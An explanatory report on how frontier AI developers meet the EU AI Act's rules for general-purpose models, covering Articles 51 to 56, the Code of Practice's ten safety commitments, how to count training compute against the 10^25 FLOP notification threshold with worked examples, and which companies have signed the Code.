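# How frontier AI developers organize compliance with the EU's general-purpose AI rules

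## What do the EU rules require of the most advanced AI models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, with stricter rules for more sensitive uses. That approach works poorly for a large language model, which one company may supply to a bank, a school and a games studio. A separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, covers the companies that make such models.

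Articles 51 and 52 define which models belong to the most capable class and how a company and the European Commission, the EU's executive, agree on a model's classification. Article 53 lists what every model maker must do. Article 54 requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which spell out ways to meet the duties.

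### Who and what the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The usual example is the language model behind a chatbot. The chatbot itself counts as a system, because it adds an interface and other parts to the model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Many models qualify, since developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. A model above the threshold may still fall outside the class if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model below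 it may be included.

The duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as one that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. The company's location makes no difference, so a Californian developer that lets customers in France use its model over the internet is a provider. The Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification is very large, so a French firm that adapts the Californian model for its own customers usually does not become one.

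The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than everyday speech does. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act ties to the level of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that others build on it. On a plain reading, even a severe harm is not a systemic risk if any small, old model could cause it just as easily.

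The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. In July 2025, the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of systemic-risk models.

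The AI Office supervises all of these companies. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. Reports sent to the Office therefore go to the institution that can fine the developer. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

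### What every provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official text of the article as it stood in July 2026, contains four main duties. A provider must write technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, what the evaluations found, the computing resources, and the energy consumption. The provider must give it to the AI Office on request but does not have to file it anywhere.

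The provider must also give a second set of documents to downstream firms, the companies that build products on the model. These firms need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have legal duties of their own. A firm that uses a language model to sort job applications, for example, has to answer for its product, which it cannot do without understanding the model. The provider has to supply this information without being asked, though it may protect its trade secrets.

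The other two duties concern training data. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted their works out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it trained the model on, following a template from the AI Office. Of the four duties, only this last one entitles the general public to see information.

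Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, do not have to produce either set of documentation. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the heavier duties by making its most capable model open-source.

### What the makers of systemic-risk models must do as well

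Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53, and most of the compliance work inside frontier developers grows out of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, on a website where that non-profit reproduces the Act, has the full wording. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
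- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

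These duties are short and leave the hardest matters open. Article 55 does not list tests, set a score that a model must stay under, or fix a level of risk at which a company has to stop. CSET similarly complained that it is unclear what the duty to "assess and mitigate" means in practice. A developer's lawyers could not turn the article into a work plan without more detail.

### The Code of Practice and its ten commitments

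The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Signing it gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but under the Act only European harmonised standards carry a formal presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation under Article 53, and the Copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should contain. Both are open to all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, matters only to what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, chaired the working groups behind this chapter, which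 is much the longest of the three. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises its ten commitments, which in brief are:

1. **Framework:** write, follow and update a standing document on how the company assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk.
2. **Risk identification:** work out which systemic risks a model could pose and describe how each might unfold.
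3. **Risk analysis:** evaluate the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Risk acceptance:** set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets them.
5. **Safety mitigations:** build in safeguards that hold up when people attack them.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model against theft and unauthorised access or release.
7. **Model Reports:** give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it reaches the market.
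8. **Responsibility:** assign the management of systemic risk to named roles, with enough resources.
9. **Serious incidents:** track them and report them within set deadlines.
10. **Records and publication:** document how the company carries out the chapter, and publish summaries where the risk calls for it.

Under Commitments 2 to 5, the company identifies the risks before release, analyses them and compares the results with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others.

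The fourth commitment is the weak point of the loop because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code requires these criteria to include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the company's models have not yet reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. CSET saw value in setting the tiers in advance, since a company then cannot quietly raise its tolerance as a release date approaches. But a company that starts with a high tolerance can follow the procedure and still release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold for deciding whether such criteria are acceptable, so the AI Office would have to use its judgment.

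The commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity closely follow Article 55. Commitment 8 goes further than the law, because signatories promise a particular division of labour. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission states that the Act "does not require any particular internal governance within the company". A provider that does not sign the Code can therefore, in principle, organise its staff as it likes, provided it can show that it meets the Act's duties.

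### Dates, fines and the amendments of 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 to any provider placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The AI Office also promised that, during that year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and help them carry out the rest.

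Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All four models on CSET's list fall into this group, but a successor released in the autumn of 2025 had to comply from its first day. Until August 2027, a company can therefore be selling a new model that must meet the full rules alongside an older one that does not yet have to.

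The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to neglecting a risk assessment and to answering a request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material, so developers have a strong reason to check what they write to the regulator as carefully as they check their models.

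In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards for high-risk systems as one reason for the postponement. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) goes from Article 50 straight to Article 56, so Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged. The maximum fine and the three August dates also remain the same.

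Two smaller changes do affect model developers. The first, in Article 56, removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which was in the original text (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). The new paragraph also makes the Commission alone responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, after taking the opinion of the European AI Board, on which the member states sit.

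The second change gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model, as with a developer's own chatbot. Certain sensitive uses and regulated products are excepted. A frontier developer will therefore often have the same regulator for its model and its best-known product.

### Meeting the rules and judging the danger

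Companies have to staff two functions to do all this work. People in the compliance function make sure the company meets its legal duties and can prove it. People in the risk management function judge how dangerous a model is and what the company should do about it. In a small company the same person may do both jobs, but the two can lead to different conclusions.

A hypothetical developer is about to release a model. Its Framework requires the company to add stronger safeguards before release if the model can complete 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. In the evaluation team's tests, the model completes 12%, so it passes by the company's own criteria. An outside evaluator has had access, the results are in the draft Model Report, and the report will reach the AI Office on time.

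Even so, two of the testers are uneasy. They have read the records of the failed attempts, and in many of them the model found the security hole but then got stuck on something trivial, such as a badly configured tool or a time limit. They suspect that a patient attacker with better tools would succeed far more often with the same model.

A compliance officer reviewing this file would find that the team followed the protocol, the score is below the limit and the documents are complete. A risk manager would ask whether 12% is a believable measure of what the model could do if someone misused it. She might have the tasks rerun with better tools to find out, or ask for the stronger safeguards anyway, and either could delay the release.

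The Code requires the company to take the testers' worry into account. The safety margin must allow for under-elicitation, which is when tests fail to bring out a model's full ability. The Model Report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning, and it must include records of attempts that play a significant role in explaining the risk. Staff must also be able to challenge decisions about systemic risk. A good compliance officer who knew of the doubts would therefore want them in the file. But someone still has to decide whether a few dozen strange records justify holding back a product, and a complete file can support either decision.

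The company can also manage risk well and still break a commitment to its regulator. Suppose it releases the model, discovers a way round the safeguards and fixes the problem within a day. It then updates its Model Report but forgets to send the new version to the AI Office within the five business days that the Code allows.

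## How does a developer know that it must notify the Commission?

The Commission relies mainly on developers to tell it that they are building a systemic-risk model. Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 52*, as it stood in July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known that it will be met". At present, the duty arises only when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when a company makes a very large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

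A developer therefore has to know its training compute, usually in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### When the two weeks begin

Building a large model starts with pretraining, a run of weeks or months in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. The developer has to reserve chips well beforehand, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total compute before the run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, and the notification may be due before training begins. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring its actual and planned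 compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if it learns that the total has passed or will pass the threshold.

The guidelines are less clear about how firm a plan must be before the developer has to notify. Suppose a research director sketches a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in January, gets the budget in April and starts training in June. The guidelines ask when the provider can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, which fits April better than January but does not fix a date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that companies notify when they commit resources to pretraining, and called for more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty. Budget approval also leaves a dated record, so a company that treats it as the trigger can show later when its two-week notification period began.

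The notification can be short. It gives the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes the method and any approximations. SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Sorbonne University copy of a Commission page, lists an AI Office mailbox for notifications. Companies that were already training or planning such a model when the duties began on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission.

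Early notification gives the AI Office time to prepare for the model to enter the market. For signatories, it also sets a deadline for the Framework. A separate question is whether the heavier duties apply to a model that the company never releases.

### Which compute counts

As a general rule, developers must count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly, but it gives enough examples to settle most cases:

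| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other work that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
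| Training helper models, such as those that score the model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to find the best 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other data on the internet.

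Reinforcement learning takes more interpretation. In this common method of post-training (the work done on a model after pretraining), the model attempts many problems and learns from how well each attempt went. The Commission's examples do not include these attempts, but the model generates them privately and learns from them, so on a plain reading they count.

Developers must also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic does not lower the total.

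### A worked example by both methods

A hypothetical developer plans a language model with 100 billion active parameters and will pretrain it on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. The usual approximation by architecture is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The factor of 6 counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here the result is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the threshold.

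The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by all the parameters would overstate their compute. The guidelines' more general method counts the operations performed in each pass, so for these models the developer multiplies by only the active parameters.

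The total also includes compute used outside pretraining. The developer's data team used an older model with 200 billion active parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data. Generation takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Post-training will add another 1.2 × 10^24. Together, these add 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission.

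The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization.

The developer has 8,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, these average 40% of their peak speed. The cluster therefore performs 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second and needs about 2.8 million seconds, or 33 days, to reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The remaining 2 × 10^24 FLOP would take it about another week.

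The two estimates agree only because the example assumes the right utilization. If the chips had averaged 45% utilization over the same 33 days, the hardware method would have put pretraining alone at just over 10^25 FLOP. The architecture method is easier to use before a run, when nobody knows how well the chips will perform. The hardware method suits irregular work such as reinforcement learning, where tokens and passes are harder to count.

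Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24, the margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, so the true figure could be above the threshold even though the estimate is below it. The guidelines compare the estimate itself with the threshold, so the margin alone does not oblige the provider to notify. But the true figure could be above the threshold whenever the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, and a cautious provider would start checking more closely at that point.

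### Keeping count inside the company

In the example, each team could truthfully report that its own work stayed below 10^25 FLOP, even though the three figures add up to more than that. Neither the Act nor the guidelines prescribe an internal process for combining the figures, but a company would find it hard to meet a two-week deadline without one.

The basic tool is a compute ledger that covers every team. Each entry would record the job, the model it contributes to, the estimated FLOP, the estimation method and the uncertainty. The ledger should track pretraining runs rather than product names, because the European Commission treats everything that one provider builds from the same large pretraining run as one model. A company that sells an upgrade under a new name may therefore still have to add the upgrade's compute to the original model's total. This interpretation can also help the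 company, because a release today may still benefit from the transitional period if the original model was on the market before August 2025.

The company also needs a compute estimate before each large run, preferably as a condition for getting the chips. The estimate should include planned post-training as well as pretraining. If the developer in the example approves the whole plan on 1 March, its notification is due by 15 March. If it approves only pretraining in March and adds the post-training budget on 1 June, it can first foresee crossing the threshold on 1 June, and its notification is due by 15 June.

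If nobody adds up the figures, the model passes the threshold unnoticed within the first day of post-training on the same cluster. The two-week notification period still starts that day, because Article 52 applies when the requirement "is met" as well as when the company foresees meeting it. The heavier duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even if the company misses the deadline. The Commission can also designate the model itself and fine the company for failing to notify.

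A named person, with a deputy, should also be responsible for sending the notification. That person should receive the forecasts and have the authority to notify the Commission without waiting for a committee. The two-week deadline leaves little time if the legal team first has to find out which research team ran which job.

Merged and distilled models need a separate counting rule. If the company averages the parameters of two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though the averaging took almost no compute. If both models came from the same pretraining run, it seems natural to count that run once, but the guidelines do not address this case.

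Distillation can have the opposite effect. Suppose a parent model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has 500 billion active parameters and generates 1 trillion tokens of text, which takes 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, even if it has gained much of the parent's ability.

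The Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A company that distils its own model should therefore have a lawyer decide and record whether the result is a new model with its own compute total or a later version of the parent.

### When a company modifies another's model

The European Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For the model in the worked example, the threshold is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

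Many companies that modify a model will not know how much compute was used to train the original, since developers often keep that figure private. If they cannot estimate it, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP when it is an ordinary general-purpose model. A company that uses more compute than the limit to modify a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must send its own notification.

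The Commission expects few modifications to be this large at present. Fine-tuning through a developer's online service also raises the question of whether the customer or the developer is modifying the model. In the Commission's view, who controls the model's parameters may be an important factor.

### Contesting the classification

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider may argue with its notification that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk. The easier argument is usually that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it falls short of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, so an amount of training compute that put a model at the frontier in 2023 may leave it well behind in 2026.

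The provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects it to submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises it to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The developer in the example, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have a stronger case than one at 10^26.

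A provider can also argue that its model is highly capable but poses no systemic risk. This argument is consistent with *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis that interprets *Article 51* as classifying a model only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The provider's safeguards will not support the argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, which means the risk must already exist.

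The provider must comply with the heavier duties while the Commission considers its argument, and those duties end only when the Commission tells the provider that the argument has succeeded. If the facts later change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much more capable, the provider must notify the Commission again.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, only one of which concerns compute. Others include the model's autonomy and its use of tools. The provider's heavier duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

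*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, as a candidate for designation. The paper correctly notes that the Act does not require 10^25 FLOP for designation. But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, and it is doubtful that ESM3 is one. Under the guidelines, a model that only simulates weather or physical systems is too narrow, even at 10^24 FLOP, and their rule of thumb covers models that generate language, images or video. The Commission would first have to accept that performing many biological tasks makes a model general-purpose. If it did not, a dangerous specialised model could fall outside this part of the Act.

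### What is known about actual notifications

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published one, so outsiders cannot check which companies have notified it, which models it has accepted as exceptions, or whether it has designated any models.

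The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that in the first year the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but it does not give the number of notifications. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist covering EU regulation, reported in March that an official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The complaint was about compliance in general, so it does not show that any company failed to notify the Commission.

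The Commission would also struggle to verify the figures it receives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing rules rely on self-reported compute figures. An outsider might estimate the size of a pretraining run from a company's chips and published details, but would find it much harder to estimate how much private data the company generated or how long it spent on reinforcement learning. Those items can determine how a model near 10^25 FLOP is classified.

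### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Critics object that the number of operations is a weak indicator of what a model can do or how people will use it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the Act's "unidimensional" thresholds for departing from the Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and took account of the context of use. The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold.

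Another gap is the compute a model uses after training. Many recent models give better answers when they use more compute on a problem, and a user can pay for that extra compute without changing the model. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user who pays for more. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU threshold with the revoked US reporting rule, which applied above 10^26 FLOP, and finds that neither attaches any duty to compute used after training.

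The main argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute before training, from the planned number of chips and length of the run, but cannot test a model for dangerous abilities until it is at least partly trained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as an indirect but objective proxy that allows early intervention, and argues that evaluations should not be the primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk. It also accepts that technical progress would soon make any fixed number outdated. The Commission likewise calls compute an "imperfect proxy", which it chose because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

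This reply works well if the threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using compute as this kind of first filter and recommends counting only pretraining, partly so that companies don't have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. That would be simpler than the EU's method, but it would leave the model in the worked example below the threshold and ignore reinforcement learning, however much of a model's ability came from it. The EU's broader count fits current development better, but it requires developers to keep the ledger and leads to more argument about what to include.

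The threshold can catch a model that poses little risk or miss a dangerous one. In the first case, the provider can contest the classification but must comply in the meantime. In the second, the Commission receives no notification and must discover the problem and designate the model itself. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and a higher threshold would make it more common unless designation worked well.

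### Proposals to change the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. Most of the pressure has been to raise it. In summer 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

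The argument for raising the threshold is that training runs have grown. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the growth at about four times a year, which would make the largest runs 64 times larger in three years. A threshold chosen in 2023 to identify frontier models would then cover many ordinary ones. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

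Other proposals would add criteria to the compute threshold instead of raising it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, kept 10^25 FLOP in its recommendations for AI regulation but would cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. This financial test would exclude a small company with a very capable model. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A study for the Commission's research centre, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggested also classifying models by their reach, which could bring more providers under the rules.

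According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of reporting on an internal note, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. Yet those criteria would matter more if the threshold rose, because the Commission would have more models to assess by them. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

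## What changes when a developer signs, partly signs or refuses the Code of Practice?

A developer of a systemic-risk model has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. Signing changes how the developer shows that it meets those duties, and probably how closely the AI Office scrutinizes the company. By September 2026, most leading Western developers had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed one chapter, and Meta had refused.

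### What a signature does in law

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider can show that it complies by relying on a code of practice, following a European harmonised standard, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means". A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. According to *Article 55.2*, a copy of the provision on the compliance website myctrl.tools, a provider that follows such a standard gets "the presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. A provider that relies on a code gets no presumption, and can rely on the code only until a standard is published. No standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so no provider has the presumption.

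The difference would matter if the AI Office doubted a company's tests for cyberattack risk. If the company had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the Office would have to assume they were good enough unless it found evidence that they were not. A signatory of the Code doesn't get the benefit of that assumption. It can point to the measures it followed, and the Office will probably take them seriously, but the Office may still conclude that the tests fell short of Article 55. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

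Complying with harmonised standards gives a developer a presumption of conformity with the Act's corresponding requirements, but complying with the Code does not. Some of the literature gets this wrong. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that compliance with the Code "provides a presumption of conformity". The law firm Mishcon de Reya had described the rule correctly in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), and the EU's amending law of July 2026 removed any doubt. Its Recital 41 describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and explains that they do not grant the presumption. A recital imposes no duties of its own, but this one agrees with the articles.

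The amendments removed the procedure for approving a code from Article 56, but Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* adds to the confusion by printing the repealed text next to its replacement. The sensible reading, which recital 41 supports, is that providers may rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission published a favourable opinion on the current Code on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

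Signing the Code may also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101, the European Commission must take account of commitments made in a code when it sets the amount, but the article does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that infringed the Act could reasonably ask for a lower fine if it had kept its commitments, but would find it harder to argue for leniency if it had signed the Code and then ignored it. The Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act or failing to cooperate with its supervision, so breaking a commitment is not a ground for a fine on its own.

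### What the Commission promises signatories

Most of the practical benefits of signing come from Commission policy. In its answers to common questions about the Code, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and says they benefit from "increased trust". The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) adds the prospect of more predictability and less administrative work. The Code makes compliance more predictable because a compliance team can work through numbered measures instead of guessing what an official will accept as a state-of-the-art evaluation.

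These promises are weaker than a legal right. The Commission could change its enforcement policy without changing the Act, and it has not exempted signatories from information requests, model evaluations or fines. It also says it takes a cooperative approach to providers of the most advanced models in general, not only signatories. It calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

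To sign, a senior executive or someone else with the authority to bind the company completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. The Commission has set no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A company can presumably decline to sign an update, but it is unclear what effect its earlier signature would then have.

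After developers sign the Code, the AI Office aims under Article 56 to have them report regularly on what they have done to carry out their commitments and what resulted. The Commission and the AI Board then evaluate whether the participants are achieving the Code's objectives.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the taskforce's announcement to 2 February 2026, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined. Members exchange views on what the commitments mean in practice, hear what the regulator expects and may comment on guidance. The Office has to convene the taskforce only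 once a year, but the group held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

For a compliance officer, these meetings may be more useful than the Commission's general promises, because both the Act and the Code leave important terms open to interpretation. A company that hears how officials interpret a term can adjust its work before it receives a formal request. Non-signatories can still respond to the AI Office's public consultations, which the taskforce does not replace, but they miss the taskforce's earlier discussions.

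One drawback of this arrangement is that it gives companies a regular opportunity to argue for lenient readings of their own commitments. The Office has published the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members, and has promised to register its meetings. From these records, outsiders can learn who belongs to the group and when it met, but not which interpretations the companies asked for or whether the Office agreed.

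### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 full signatories and listed xAI separately. The 21 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, as well as companies such as the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The total is a poor measure of how well the Code covers the most dangerous models, because the safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies that make systemic-risk models. Other signatories may apply that chapter voluntarily, but the Commission expects them to name the models concerned.

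An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight are no longer on it: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta has since joined.

The Commission does not explain the removals on its page. The companies may have withdrawn, closed or changed their names. The Commission also allowed potential future providers to sign, so it may have later removed some companies that never had a model of their own. All eight are small, and none is a leading model developer, so the shorter list is not evidence that frontier companies are abandoning the Code.

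The large signatories' public reasons were mostly practical. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

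A company can sign the Code without liking the law. Mistral was among the European companies that had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, and it signed after the Commission declined. OpenAI's position seems to have been stable. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, July 2026) reported that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

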